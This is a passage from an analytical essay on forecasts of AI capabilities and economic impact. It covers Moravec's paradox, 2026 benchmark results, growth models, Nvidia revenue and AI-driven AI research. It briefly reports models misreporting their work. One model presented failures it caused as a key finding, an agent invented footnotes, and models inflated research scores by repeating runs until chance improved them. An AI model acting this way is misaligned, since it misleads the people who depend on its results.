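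Erdil and Narayanan disagree less about verifiers than they seem to. Erdil also thinks a task is harder when feedback is hard to get. But human lawyers become competent without anyone grading millions of their arguments, so by the brain argument there must be some way to learn from sparse feedback. The lack of verifiers is then an obstacle for present training methods, and it could delay human-level legal reasoning for a long time without making it impossible. It is a stronger reason to doubt that AI will far surpass people in such fields, which is mainly what Narayanan doubts.

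He also warns about the other end of Erdil's list, where people who believe in the paradox tend to assume that robots will improve slowly. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem too, until deep learning on graphics chips transformed it around 2012. The main ideas behind that advance dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared.

### What AI did in 2026

Mathematics has gone as Erdil predicted. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a score of 35.4 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. By September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model had reached 97.6 percent on a revised version. Astra has also helped to prove new results, including one about the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann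 had recently lowered the bound to 240. Astra helped to lower it to 186.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its latest model solved two open theoretical physics problems about black holes. Scores on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work done on a computer, rose from 21.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2. Progress in software has also been fast but is less complete. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 69.9 percent on one demanding coding benchmark and 49.1 percent on another.

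So Erdil was right to expect that AI would soon do work that requires scientific skill. The successes are weaker evidence for his method, because AI was already improving fast at mathematics and code when he made the list. Someone extrapolating from that progress in December 2024 could have put both at the top of the list without reasoning about evolution.

They also fit Narayanan's account, since proofs and programs are unusually easy to check. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models before release, called Mythos 5.2 (the same model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards) a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". To tell the two views apart, one has to look at research whose results can't be checked against a known answer.

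Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models still did not meet Epoch's standard.

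A model that can improve a famous theorem but can't be trusted to run a pilot study is roughly what Narayanan would expect. This result doesn't contradict Erdil, who predicted early automation only for the "abstract reasoning parts" of research, but it shows that much of a researcher's job falls outside those parts.

The order looks least secure in robotics. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, against 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. The benchmark tests how well a model handles objects with two robot arms, but Hinchcliffe (2026) points out in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that it does so in a simulation. Anthropic also ran the test itself. Real pipes and patients are much less predictable. Even so, a general model more than doubled its manipulation score from one version to the next, which is a good reason to take Narayanan's warning about false comfort seriously.

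AI has also been weak at operating a computer by sight. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter's website, a dull job that takes about two hours. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that one agent struggled to copy and paste, and another invented the footnotes. Ho thought this might be an example of Moravec's paradox and gave AI a 10 percent chance of managing the whole job by the end of the year. By November Fable 5.2 scored 89.3 percent, with partial credit, on OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. The weakness was shrinking fast, though the score doesn't prove that Fable 5.2 could publish the article.

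### Measuring remote work

In March 2025 Erdil complained that there were no high-quality benchmarks for remote work, and predicted that AI would do very badly on them if they existed. Two such benchmarks appeared that autumn, and AI did very badly on only one of them.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

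*Remote Labor Index* reported that no system scored above 2.5 percent at the benchmark's launch. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

The index allows a small test of Erdil's warning about straight-line extrapolation. Early in 2026 the best published score was 4.17 percent. A line through that score and the launch score would have reached 100 percent in the 2040s and completely failed to predict the scores of the next nine months. Extrapolating growth rates would have worked much better. From launch to July, the best score doubled about every three months. Four more months at that pace gives 40 percent, almost exactly what Fable 5.2 achieved.

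Some of that accuracy was luck. The Center for AI Safety had given the models in the July test better tools, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticize their drafts, so not all of the rise came from the models. Progress after July was also uneven. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent, and then a single release nearly doubled the score. But the pattern fits Erdil's view that extrapolation starts to work once AI has some minimal competence at a task.

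Forecasters often extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. That method fails on this index, where the models did no worse on long projects than on short ones. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game.

For the other benchmark, OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks in 44 occupations from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. AI never scored near zero on this benchmark. The best models were already approaching the experts' quality in the first test, and in April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the experts on 84.9 percent of tasks.

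The same model, GPT-5.5, completed only 6.3 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. These projects are far larger, and many need specialist software for 3D design or video, where the models were weak. "Remote work" is therefore too broad a category for Erdil's distinction between tasks AI can and can't do, and a forecaster who knew only one of the two scores would have been badly misled. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, warn that even high scores on both benchmarks would not mean AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained.

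Erdil also expects new abilities to appear suddenly. The largest study of that question, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of abrupt jumps. It used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 work tasks. The tasks were all text-based ones that language models can address, so the study is good evidence that AI improves steadily at such work, which Erdil would not dispute, but it can't show how AI gains abilities it previously lacked.

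## From automated tasks to economic growth

Erdil says in the essay that new abilities will bring large economic gains, but he explains how in other articles. His explanation starts with what limits investment today. A company that keeps buying machines without hiring soon has more machines than its staff can use, so further investment adds less and less. If AI could do the staff's work, the company could buy labor as well as machines, which would weaken that limit.

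### Reinvesting the gains

An input's output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one percent. Erdil and Barnett put the figure for labor in the US economy at about 0.6, so doubling labor multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. If businesses use the extra output to double their buildings and equipment, output rises to roughly twice its original level. Some of that output can pay for chips and data centers that run more AI workers, and the cycle repeats. Erdil and Barnett also expect a larger economy to learn more from experience, which would speed up growth, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more.

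*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, simulates this loop. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do more kinds of tasks and more of each. Output rises, and part of it is reinvested. Fast expansion is costly in the model, and users can add an input in fixed supply, such as land. The model leaves out shortages of training data, new kinds of tasks, and productivity growth from anything but AI. It also assumes that a benevolent planner makes every investment decision. Its most important assumption is that more computing power will automate more tasks, so it can't test whether Erdil is right about AI's abilities, only show what would follow if he is.

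### Broad automation or research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett disagree with the heads of AI companies, who tend to describe AI's benefits as discoveries, such as cures for diseases. Erdil and Barnett accept that an AI used only for research and development (R&D) could add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they think the same AI would add more if businesses used it for all the ordinary labor outside R&D.

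Their first argument is historical. US labor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and they credit research with 0.4 percentage points of that, split evenly between private and public research. Capital investment accounts for about half of the growth, and much of the rest comes from better management, practice, and the spread of existing knowledge. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labor overall as on research labor.

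This probably understates how much research contributes to growth. Businesses invest partly because research has produced machines worth buying, and without new technology they would start to run out of good investments. Erdil and Barnett do consider a much more generous estimate that attributes all TFP growth to research. Even then, they calculate, research spending has an output elasticity of only about 0.3, half that of labor.

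Their second argument is that research jobs need much more than reasoning. They judged that abstract reasoning was enough for six of 14 tasks that a US government database lists for medical scientists, including only one of the five most important. Scientists also have to handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and manage long projects. Erdil and Barnett argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary jobs.

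Medical science is a convenient example, though, because it involves physical work such as handling tissue samples. AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so for them the argument has to depend on two other real obstacles, long projects and messy working environments.

Critics of the article have given several reasons why AI research might be automated early. AI researchers are so well paid that replacing them would make sense even if the first capable systems were expensive to run. Few regulations require a human to do the work. Occasional brilliance can also be enough in research, since a bad idea does little harm and one good idea can make up for many failures, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. And AI companies understand this job better than any other. One critic added that even if broad automation did more for growth, a country that first automated research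 on AI, chips and weapons would gain more power.

Others objected that the past contribution of research may be a poor guide to what it would contribute without human limits. Past research was slow partly because people can hold only a few things in mind at once and scientists take decades to train. Tools that sped up some of their tasks left those limits in place.

Barnett answered some of this by defining "value" more exactly. The claim is that automating research alone would raise output by significantly less than automating all other labor. It does not mean that technological progress matters less, because progress also needs infrastructure, equipment and people outside the laboratory. This narrower claim doesn't cover military power, or the worth of a cure beyond what it adds to output, and it leaves open which jobs AI will take over first.

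### The software-only singularity

AI research could still be a special case, because AI that improved its own software could run more and better AI researchers on the same computers. If this loop kept accelerating without new hardware, the result would be a software-only singularity. Erdil and Barnett think such a singularity would be about as likely as not if research needed only effort. But research also needs computing power for experiments. They think effort and computing power are complements, so a shortage of computing power would eventually hold back progress, however many researchers there were.

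How soon that happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. For labor and capital in US manufacturing, they cite an estimate of 0.7, and they say a value that low in AI research would end the loop before software became ten times as efficient. A simple version of the standard formula, with equal weight on effort and computing power, shows why. If computing power is fixed and effort is unlimited, research can speed up by at most:

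Maximum speedup = 2^(σ / (1 − σ))

With σ at 0.7, the limit is about 5. At 0.9 it is 512, and at 1 or above there is no limit. So a modest change in σ turns a brief acceleration into an enormous one, and Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate of σ for AI research. Manufacturing is only loosely comparable to AI research. Their argument is a good reason not to assume a software-only singularity will happen, but it doesn't show that one is improbable.

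### Twenty years to automate remote work

Erdil (2025) based a forecast on this picture in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. The article, published on April 26, seven weeks after the essay, gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. In a podcast conversation with Barnett from around the same time, Erdil said 30 years, down from 40 in November 2023.

Erdil starts by estimating how much the world pays each year for jobs that people can do from home, which he uses as a threshold. In the US, labor receives about 60 percent of GDP, and these jobs account for 46 percent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so the same share elsewhere would make the total $30 trillion. Erdil lowers the figure to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then estimates that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker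 of AI chips, would reach that level in seven to eight years if it kept growing at its recent exponential rate.

The threshold is only a rough marker. If AI did remote work much more cheaply than people, customers might never spend close to $20 trillion on it, and Nvidia would receive only part of what they spent.

Erdil doesn't expect the exponential trend to last. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and then its growth slowed about tenfold. He prefers to assume that the growth rate falls by around 30 percent each time revenue doubles. Nvidia's revenue in early 2025 would have to double seven times to reach $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, that would take seven years. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, it would take 26 years. This simple calculation gives a longer time than his median estimate,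 but it shows how much the timing depends on the slowdown. He gave full automation within ten years a 30 percent chance.

He also checks the date against computing power. He assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaces. He estimates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could pay for 10^26 FLOP/s, about ten times the total for all human brains. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-center chips supplied about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the equivalent of four million brains. By October 2026, Epoch AI had written that the data centers under construction could support more AI agents than the US has workers. If those agents can do whole jobs, Erdil assumed too high a computing requirement.

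Erdil's essay doesn't rule out extrapolating revenue, though doing so looks like what he warned against in March. The essay is about which tasks AI will learn, and a score near zero gives a forecaster no trend to extrapolate. Revenue does have a trend, which already reflects new abilities, since customers bought more chips as models learned to program. Unlike Acemoglu's estimate, a revenue extrapolation doesn't depend on a fixed list of tasks.

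That resolves most of the conflict. However, revenue could reach $20 trillion only if AI learned to do much that it could not do in 2025, and the trend is no reason to think that it will. For the last part of the rise, Erdil relies on the kind of evidence he distrusts elsewhere. He also predicts a slowdown by extrapolating from the internet boom, which had already led him to a wrong prediction once. He said in the podcast that he had expected the revenue of AI laboratories to grow more slowly as they got bigger, and that this had hardly happened.

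### Nvidia's revenue since the forecast

When Erdil wrote, Nvidia (2025) had most recently reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025, or $157 billion at an annual rate. Seven quarters later, in November 2026, Nvidia reported $115.8 billion, or $463 billion annualized. Erdil had also described a linear path, on which annualized revenue would keep rising by $20 billion every quarter, as it had since early 2023, but he thought this was clearly too pessimistic.

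| Path from January 2025 | Annualized revenue after seven quarters |
|---|---|
| Linear, $20 billion more each quarter | $297 billion |
| Exponential, reaching $20 trillion in eight years | $454 billion |
| Exponential, reaching $20 trillion in seven years | $528 billion |
| Actual | $463 billion |

Revenue has stayed on the exponential path, near its lower edge. The level of revenue alone can't rule out Erdil's slower path, because the two paths hardly differ during the first doubling or so. The growth rate is more informative. On his slower path, yearly growth should have fallen from 78 percent to around 50 percent after revenue nearly tripled, but it rose to 103 percent. The company's forecast gives some support to the slower path. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the company expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, which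 would leave it just below the eight-year path.

At the average pace since January 2025, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion in late 2032. So far, the extrapolation that Erdil called unrealistic has been more accurate than the slowdown he considered more likely. But customers buy chips for work they expect AI to do later, so rising sales are a poor measure of how much work AI has already taken over. Sales growth may also slow, since internet revenue looked unstoppable for ten years too.

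### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people supervised the work.

Outside evidence suggests this help matters. Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment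 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

AI does far worse when it has to carry out a project from start to finish. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had not seen. The better model achieved 15 percent of the paper's gains after an adjustment for slower training. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Newer models that had probably memorized the paper still fell short of its results. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, people at AI companies still set the research priorities and judge which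 results to pursue.

Both kinds of evidence can be right, because a company can speed up without handing over whole projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI made 26 percent of the work a hundred times faster and left the rest unchanged, the total would speed up by 1/(0.74 + 0.0026), or only about 1.35 times. If METR's central estimate is right, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people lead.

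This counts against one of Erdil's predictions. In April 2025 he wrote that he did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. By autumn 2026 progress had probably accelerated that much at one leading company, while most US businesses still did not use AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected the acceleration either.

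Erdil's prediction that AI will replace a large share of the general workforce before it takes over research completely is harder to judge, because AI has done neither. Still, if he is right, it would be surprising for AI to go from doing almost none of one company's research to doing a quarter of it in six months, with no comparable change in ordinary employment.

Whether a software-only singularity will happen is also unresolved. Erdil gave a 10 percent chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's computing power no more than doubled. A twofold acceleration is well short of that. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against an early stop. But AI companies are adding computing power quickly, so we can't tell from their experience what would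 happen if the supply stayed fixed.

### Slow deployment

Narayanan objects more generally to forecasts of rapid change. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that even breakthrough technologies take a long time to reach the market and spread, because the supporting infrastructure doesn't exist yet. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago.

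The second example is less convincing than the first, since Waymo spent much of that time getting the cars to work. Electrification is also an imperfect guide to remote work, because factory owners had to rebuild around electric motors, whereas an AI agent can use the software that office workers already have. Even so, companies would have to decide what to delegate, who checks it and who is liable for mistakes. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores.

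The objection affects how soon new AI abilities would raise output, and therefore the whole cycle of reinvestment, but not the essay's claim that forecasters underestimate what AI will learn to do. In the podcast, Erdil expected to wait about 35 years for economic growth above 5 percent a year, so he was already allowing for a long delay. The objection is a bigger problem for people who expect explosive growth soon after AI matches human abilities.

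Slow deployment is also a problem for Erdil and Barnett's order of events. Broad automation requires millions of businesses to change how they work, but a few AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for anyone else. The more slowly the rest of the economy deploys AI, the more likely AI research is to be automated first, even if automating ordinary labor is worth far more in the end.
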